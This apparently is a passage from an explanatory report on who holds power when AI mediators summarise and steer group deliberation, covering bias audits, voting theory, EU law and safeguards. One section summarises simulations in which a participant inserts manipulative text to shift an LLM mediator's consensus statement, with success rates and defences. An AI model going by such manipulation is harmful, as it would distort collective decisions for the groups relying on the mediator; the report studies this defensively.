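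The gap shrank so much when only the instructions changed that a difference between the posts can't explain it, even if pro-life posts contain more claims that Grok could back up. The audit is therefore good evidence that X controls this bias, but it isn't evidence that X wanted it, since the guideline doesn't mention abortion and whoever wrote it may never have tested it on the subject. The posts date from 2016 and cover a single issue, so the same guideline might have a different effect on newer posts or other issues.

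The intent behind a system has legal consequences. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. They conclude that those rules would not apply to a button that explains posts, whatever its effect on readers, because it has no such stated purpose.

X wrote the instructions and also runs the platform, much as it sets the weights in its feed ranking. JPMorgan likewise both makes and uses Proxy IQ. But when a town buys a tool, the vendor's built-in instructions come first and the officer adds hers, perhaps without ever seeing the vendor's.

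### What the organiser decides

Polis, a consultation platform that predates today's language models, provides some evidence on how makers and organisers divide this power. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each.

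The developer of Polis decided which statements get priority and limited the software to reporting between two and five opinion groups. It could therefore never report seven groups in a town that had seven, yet news stories and research papers often lead with the reported number as a discovery about the public. The organiser writes the opening statements, sets the rules for accepting new ones, and decides whom to invite and when to remind them. Participants can propose statements, but they had access to fewer than half of the statements generated in a conversation.

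Organisers who use language models can also adjust settings that members never see. *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, by Matt Pearce, quotes the academics Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who warned in a response to the Habermas Machine study that changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selected as most representative.

Organisers would hold much of their power even without AI. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the major weakness of citizens' assemblies as their dependence on sponsors and organising committees, which choose the experts, the priorities and the pace. Assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the questions they are given. The paper suggests that AI-generated collective judgments may be more attractive in this respect. That would be true of a system that let people raise any subject,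 but not of one that asks residents which roads to repair first.

In a single consultation, the organiser usually has the most power. She can change the question, rewrite the instructions, switch to another model or discard the summary, while the maker can do none of this for one particular town. Her advantage shrinks if she accepts the default settings, as a busy organiser probably will, and she can't correct a bias she hasn't noticed.

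### One model in a hundred towns

The balance of power could look different when many groups use the same model. Suppose 100 towns each have £2 million to spend, and each has a secretary whose drafting mistakes typically move £50,000 towards or away from roads. If the mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel out, and average road spending across the towns is typically off by only £5,000. If all the towns use one model that makes the same mistake everywhere, the average is off by the full £50,000, or £5 million in total. An individual council would hardly notice a mistake affecting 2.5 per cent of its money.

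Human secretaries aren't fully independent, though. They read the same newspapers and learn the same professional habits. If r is the correlation between any two towns' mistakes, the typical error in the average is

£50,000 × √(r + (1 − r)/100)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) provides correlations to use in this formula. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In the formula, a correlation of 0.2 gives an error of about £23,000, and 0.77 gives about £44,000. On those figures, replacing secretaries with AI would roughly double the shared error rather than multiply it by ten, even if the towns used different companies' models.

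Forecasting differs from summarising, so this is only an illustration. The high correlation may also have another explanation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and some questions are hard for everybody. An event that surprised the whole world would make all three models wrong in the same direction, even if they had nothing in common.

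The shared errors may also have come from people. Human forecasters showed a similar pattern of bias across five subject areas before ChatGPT's launch, though five data points are very few for a correlation. If the models learned their biases from human writing, a hundred human secretaries might have the same biases as the software that replaced them.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT became available. On 179 questions open before and after the launch, Spiro detected no movement beyond what one would expect as people learned more about the true answer. But the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy the models than councillors with 4,000 unread replies have.

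The claim that one mediator could push many groups in the same direction has therefore been argued but not yet shown. A simple first test would be to collect replies from many towns, copy each set with "roads" and "library" swapped, and see whether the model's summaries favour the same service in both versions. Human clerks would summarise the same sets to provide a baseline. A stronger test would give the tool to randomly chosen towns first, then check whether their budgets move in a common direction compared with those of the towns still waiting.

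One advantage of a shared error is that the maker can correct it everywhere at once. For the same reason, the maker could introduce a new bias in a hundred councils with a single update, which no secretary could do. Tessler and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such models, list who should train and run an AI mediator among the issues to settle before anyone uses one in practice.

### Members who learn to game it

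The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. Its makers acknowledge that some users may learn to manipulate the result after using it several times, even without understanding exactly how it works.

The simplest way to manipulate the result is to exaggerate. Suppose a mediator proposes the average of what five residents say the library should get. Four say 20 per cent. If the fifth honestly says 30, the proposal is 22 per cent, but if she says 100, it is 36. Overstating how strongly she feels doesn't help her in a system that counts rankings, as the Habermas Machine does. She may still gain by misreporting her order of preference, as Adams did when she voted against roads, her favourite, to keep the library from winning. Voting theorists have proved that every rule for choosing among three or more possible winners sometimes rewards misreporting, unless one person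 dictates the result.

Language models add another weakness, because a member can slip in text meant to influence the software rather than express an opinion. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated this with opinions that people in the UK had written for the Habermas Machine experiments, but used other models. He replaced one person's contribution in each group with manipulative text and checked whether the consensus statement's position changed.

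With a small Llama model and no defences, manipulation changed the position of the group's statement in 57.9 per cent of cases. All seven models tested were more vulnerable when the group's original statement took no clear side, which tends to happen when opinion is evenly balanced. Manipulation would therefore work best on the questions where the group most needs an impartial mediator. With nearly all the models, it also succeeded more often when it favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that want independence from the UK. A member's power to manipulate the outcome may thus depend partly on the model's tendencies.

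A set of defences cut the rate to 20.2 per cent, but they also changed the position of about 15 per cent of statements when nobody was cheating. Part of the improvement came from training the model to follow the majority of the replies. This training makes it harder for one member to hijack the statement, but it gives more power to whoever decided that the majority should prevail.

These are simulations with fairly small models, so they show what a determined member could do but not how often people try. Gaming the software also has a narrower reach than the other kinds of power, because a resident who fools it affects only one statement, and she may have rivals trying to do the same.

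### What a human chair can do

Defenders of AI mediators argue that without one, a chair decides who speaks, a consultant writes up the options, or the loudest member wears everyone else down. Pearce describes a video call of a dozen people in which half never speak and the rest make the decision. Tessler and colleagues add that well-resourced groups can dominate traditional consultations, and that no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. They also report that people saw the Habermas Machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. Whether that perception is an advantage or a risk depends on whether the machine really is impartial.

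There is good evidence that a partisan moderator can change a group's decision. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), 107 students discussed two questions about the requirements for their own course in groups of about five, then took binding votes. They didn't know they were in an experiment. Randomly chosen moderators argued for one of the options, while the others stayed neutral. When moderators backed the less popular option, its support rose by about 20 percentage points on both questions.

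Real chairs sometimes go much further. At the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the researchers saw moderators interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten people. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006), which Spada and Vreeland also cite, describes a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe where the organisers assigned discussion leaders at random. Differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in what groups decided.

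Human facilitators don't always have this effect. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues ran a nationwide deliberation in Tanzania on how to use natural gas revenue, with national experts and small-group discussions, and found no evidence that facilitators had influenced the results. A fair assessment would therefore compare an AI mediator with a well-trained chair as well as a domineering one.

Few experiments compare AI and human facilitators directly. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes one in which 281 groups of five worked with a human facilitator, an AI facilitator or neither. But its task, like the hiring task, depended on members pooling what each knew. The experiment can test which facilitator helps a group pool information, but not which would push a council further on a question of values, such as choosing between roads and libraries.

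### Who loses power to the software

When an AI mediator replaces a chair or a consultant, some of that person's power passes to the officer who sets up the software. A consultant, for example, has some discretion over the write-up and may refuse to change a finding because her name is on the report, but an officer who dislikes the software's draft can run it again.

If everyone writes privately, the loudest member loses an advantage and people who would never speak in a meeting benefit. But well-resourced groups can write too, and Pearce expects AI mediation to encourage more sophisticated "astroturfing", in which an organised campaign poses as a spontaneous movement.

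People who are good at bringing others together also lose power, though this is less obvious. Pearce, a former labour organiser, describes how a union can use one-to-one conversations, surveys and evening meetings to build a position that at least 90 per cent of its members support. Software that combines everyone's private views may reach a similar position in an afternoon without an organiser. But it can't easily distinguish a shop steward who has earned the right to speak for forty colleagues from a member who talks at length but speaks only for himself, and both lose their influence if each written reply counts once.

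## Which safeguards limit a mediator's power?

Safeguards have to limit an AI mediator's influence over the question, the options, their order or the information members see, because the mediator has no vote. Experiments support some of the usual safeguards, while others are based on models, proposals or users' reports.

| Safeguard | What it mainly limits | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Members can propose questions and amend drafts | Choice of questions and options | Voting theory and committee experiments |
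| Summaries link each claim to the original comments | Choice of information | A proposed standard |
| Participants correct the AI's account | Choice of information and wording | Reports from users and facilitators |
| Members compare several mediators | Choice of information and options | An experiment on individuals |
| Trials include groups without the mediator | Nothing directly, but they reveal steering | Randomised experiments |
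| Organisers publish instructions and model versions | Hidden choices by makers and organisers | An audit that traced a bias |
| Organisers change or reset the mediator | Accumulation | A mathematical model and the history of proxy advisers |

### The right to propose and amend

The right to amend would remove the setter's advantage in the school-budget model. It would also help the panel of five residents who saw only draft A, if one of the three who prefer B thinks to propose it. It would not help in the library case if nobody on the council knows that residents asked for longer hours.

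The main drawback of open amendment is the staff time it takes. Councillors can't use their right to amend if their officers can't estimate the cost of a fourth package before the deadline. Open amendment can also bring back voting cycles, in which every option would lose a majority vote to some other option. Whoever chooses when to stop voting then determines the result.

### The Stanford platform's rules

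The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which the Chilean Senate used in 2021, gives members part of this right. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains that each speaker gets 45 seconds before the next person in a visible queue takes over, and that the software doesn't summarise the discussion or take positions. More than 30,000 people had used the platform by the end of 2025, usually in video groups of 8 to 15.

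Before an event, the organisers prepare arguments for and against each proposal, and people vet them. During the discussion, the AI tracks which arguments the group has neglected. A member who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which may ask what she thinks of one of the neglected arguments. The AI can therefore choose which argument to raise but can't write a new one.

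Most AI interventions in a live discussion need a human's approval. For example, if the software scores a remark as toxic, it polls the other members and passes the result to a supervisor, who decides what to do. But the software needs no approval to prompt members to speak.

Members also control some of the process. Any member can call a vote on moving to the next topic, which passes if more than half of those responding agree, with a minimum of two votes. The software moves on anyway once a topic has used 120 per cent of its allotted time. In an optional final 15 minutes, members write questions for a panel of experts, rank them, suggest improvements and choose two.

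These rules give members real power over the pace and over what the experts hear, but little over the proposals. The organiser chooses the proposals, which arguments appear on screen by default, and usually their order. Administrators can watch a room unseen, force the result of a vote on whether to move on, or send the room to a different stage. After the discussions, the organiser can have AI merge questions from different rooms, so the experts may answer a question that no participant wrote.

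Two randomised trials have tested the platform as a whole. In Finland, Grönlund and colleagues assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, to use ordinary video chat with a human moderator, or to use the platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted similarly in all three. Reul and colleagues found mostly the same in Nepal, with an audio-only version. This is good evidence that the software leaves opinions close to where human moderation would. But the trials can't show which rule is responsible for this, and slanted briefing material could shift opinions the same way in all the groups.

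### Can AI facilitate without deciding?

The Stanford rules fit many designers' principle that AI should help people deliberate and leave the decisions to them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest case for it. They argue that good deliberation has been too expensive for more than a few hundred people because it needs trained facilitators, venues and pay for participants. They say AI could cheaply prompt people to reflect, group thousands of opinions and keep discussions civil. But they also argue that the benefits of deliberation, such as empathy and better-considered views, come from people doing the deliberating themselves, so AI should stay at arm's length from formal decisions.

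The paper distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that writes a consensus statement, which risks replacing their deliberation. It also proposes that people validate what the AI writes, that the AI offer several options because a single one could anchor people's thinking, and that its use be optional.

However, the paper supports AI systems that adjust the order of comments and suggest neglected aspects of a debate, which are both forms of agenda power. It supports ordering with evidence that participants felt better represented and thought the process fairer when comments ran from views like their own to different ones. That doesn't show whether the order changed their decisions. In the charity experiment, Gemini had instructions not to introduce its own ideas, yet groups gave the women's fund up to 5.5 points less than groups without a facilitator.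 If that finding holds up, an AI can keep to its permitted role and still change how a group allocates money.

Barring an AI mediator from making decisions still helps protect a group's formal authority. A council that can reject a draft is better off than one bound by it, and people can hold its members responsible for the vote. It also helps if the AI selects from statements residents wrote instead of generating its own, because the residents' list exists independently of the AI and anyone can check what it passed over. But a rule against deciding doesn't prevent the mediator from steering the group, so members also need to see what it left out and be able to put it back before the vote.

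### Links to the original comments

Writing for Reboot Democracy, Noveck proposes that AI summaries be traceable to the underlying evidence and that the people they represent be able to contest them. In a town's summary of residents' comments, for example, "Residents want the roads mended" would link to every comment behind it. A councillor could then see that some residents wanted this only if the town also lowered the kerbs.

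Links of this kind let readers catch invented or distorted claims but not omissions, because a missing claim has no link. Omissions may be the more common problem, since reviewers correcting Consult's labels added about three times as many as they removed.

The software could also list every comment that the summary doesn't cite. Suppose 60 of the 100 comments are uncited, including all 12 about disabled access. A councillor who reads ten of the 60 at random has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one access request, and about a 65 per cent chance of finding two or more, which is when she might notice a pattern. A random sample is much less likely to reveal a minority view that appears in only one comment in a thousand. Letting more people read the original comments can also reduce residents' privacy.

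### Letting participants correct the account

Dembrane, a tool from a Dutch company, lets participants check the AI's account before they go home. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes how people scan a code, talk in small groups and record the conversation on their own phones. The software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes, and participants then challenge and refine its interpretation.

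This could catch mistakes like GPT-5 mini's misreading of one member's figure in the charity experiment. The person misquoted is most likely to notice, provided she has more than the four seconds that group had.

Dembrane says organisers have used it in almost 3,000 projects, which shows demand but not whether corrections improve the result. A Ukrainian test gives a reason for caution. According to Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026), the organisers' own instructions led the tool to favour majority opinions, and minority voices got lost. The organisers concluded that minority views need a separate instruction. They also found that the results became more nuanced the more often they returned to the tool during the discussion. (Even at a discount, the monthly subscription was a noticeable expense for Ukrainian civil society groups.)

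A session for correcting the mediator's account may not protect a minority if participants vote on corrections by a show of hands, since the majority may be happy with an account that favours it. Asking each participant whether the account represents their own point would protect the minority better.

Showing people the AI's summary can also steer them. Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 professional facilitators for *Facilitation in the AI Era*. The facilitators wanted participants to be able to endorse or challenge AI summaries, but warned that showing a live overview could bias participants' reactions, steer the outcome or reinforce tensions. Having each group write down its main points before it sees the AI's summary can reduce this risk. These safeguards don't help people who are absent from the session. As Consultation Guru points out, analysing participants' views more accurately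 doesn't make the participants more representative of everyone the decision affects.

### Comparing several mediators

A second or third mediator limits the first one's control over information, because members can see where the summaries differ. This works best if the mediators fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three models omits the access requests 40 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three omit them together about 6 per cent of the time. But if half of each model's failures have a shared cause, such as a habit of sorting comments by service, they do so about 21 per cent of the time.

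In the experiment with panels of AI advisers, people relied less on the advisers when they disagreed, but did not reliably make better decisions. The experiment tested individuals, so a council might do better or worse. Running another model costs little, but reading several summaries and checking the original comments where they conflict takes time. If one officer reads all the summaries and forwards only the one she likes, she gains more power over the agenda than if she had received a single summary.

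### Trials that measure decisions

A trial can show whether the mediator needs restrictions, although it doesn't impose any. The organiser randomly assigns some groups to work without the mediator and compares their decisions with those of the groups that use it. An organiser who measured only satisfaction would have missed the shift away from the women's fund.

Trials of this kind need many groups. Suppose the share of the town's budget that panels give the library has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, even without a mediator. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points, the town would need just over 50 panels with the mediator and as many without. At five residents per panel, that is more than 500 people. With ten panels of each kind, the town could reliably detect only a shift of about 13 points, or £260,000. Most towns would therefore have to pool their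 trials.

The Stanford platform's software randomly skips some of its prompts to speak, so Gelauff and colleagues can estimate how well the prompts work. A town could similarly have its mediator omit summaries at random and check whether members' next proposals differ. This would be easier than setting up separate panels and would measure short-term effects, but it couldn't show the effect of using the mediator for a whole meeting.

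### Publishing instructions and versions

Publishing a mediator's instructions lets outsiders see choices that makers and organisers would otherwise make in private. Because X published its instructions to Grok, Tsirtsis and colleagues were able to trace most of the bias on abortion to one guideline. An outsider with only Grok's answers could have measured the bias but would have struggled to find its cause.

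Publication helps only if somebody runs such tests, and few councillors will. Testers also need to know the model's version, since updates can change the results. Gelauff and colleagues publish a history of their software for this reason. For example, the platform replaced its toxicity scorer in 2026, so the history matters to anyone comparing how often it flagged abusive speech.

However, published instructions may help people game the mediator. A campaign that knows how many replies a theme needs before the software considers it can organise that many. A council could reduce this risk by publishing the instructions after the consultation closes, but then residents could not object to a bad instruction in time.

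### Changing or resetting the mediator

Replacing the mediator does more to stop it from accumulating power over time than to stop it from steering any one decision. In Oberman's model, frequent resets can remove an adviser's incentive to make people rely on it, but a new tool can be just as biased as the old one. Leaving a mediator is also easier for an organisation like JPMorgan, which could build its own replacement for its proxy advisers.

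A town can keep the option of replacing its mediator by storing the original replies in a format that other software can read, and by having staff prepare a few budget lines by hand each year. This work uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save. The safeguard also depends on replacing the mediator rather than the group's members. US term limits replaced legislators, and the executive branch gained power.

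### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those meant to influence voting. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the intended purpose of a system in this category must be to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, and people must be directly exposed to its output. The system can qualify even if it doesn't change any votes.

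Most deliberation tools would not be covered. Local elections and referendums count, but a council's budget vote is neither. A tool built to summarise residents' views also has no stated aim of influencing a vote. The guidelines explicitly exclude general recommender systems that may influence political opinions but are not intended to affect votes.

A referendum could produce harder cases. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes the example of an app that compares a voter's answers with the parties' positions and recommends the closest match, but it has no example of a deliberation tool. A mediator that told each resident which side of a local referendum best fitted her views would be much like the app, though one that neutrally summarized the arguments probably would not.

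The European Commission is stricter about courts than about councils. Software that only transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but it could be if it also summarises or selects the key arguments for a judge. A council's AI mediator may do the same for councillors without being classed as high-risk, even though its summary may determine which options they consider.

In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the detailed examples in the draft guidelines but wants the category to cover recommender systems specially tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The AI Act's duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

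The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT notes. A live AI facilitator will generally have to make clear that it is an AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues explain that the duty to disclose covers written text when an organisation uses AI to inform the public on matters of public interest. This could include a council that publishes an AI summary, but the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Even if a summary is labelled as AI-written, residents can't learn from the label what the summary left out.

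### When members delegate the checking

Most of these safeguards give people more to read: links, lists of uncited comments, rival summaries and instructions. A council that bought an AI mediator because it had too much to read will be tempted to give this extra reading to AI as well.

Using a model to check the mediator's summaries can be an improvement over relying on staff. If a summary omits ten points, tired staff might find three of them, while the model might find eight. But once the staff stop checking, they have nothing to compare the model's results with. If an update reduces the number it finds from eight to four, its report may look just as reassuring as before.

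The checking model also gains some agenda power, because its instructions define what counts as an omission. For example, the town might tell it to ignore any point raised by fewer than 5 per cent of residents. If the model treats kerbs, ramps, doors, gates and buses as separate points, none reaches 5 per cent, and it will approve a summary that leaves out all 12 access requests.

Human approval can shrink in a similar way. A 2022 event on the Stanford platform filled 890 rooms over four sessions. Supervisors can hardly listen to that many conversations, so they depend largely on software and participants to flag remarks for review. They still decide what to do about each flagged remark, but they may never hear the rest.

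A council can test the staff and the model that check its summaries by having an officer remove five known points from a draft and count how many of the omissions they catch. If they miss all five, they very probably catch fewer than 45 per cent of such omissions. The test takes little effort, but the officer must restore the missing points before the council votes.
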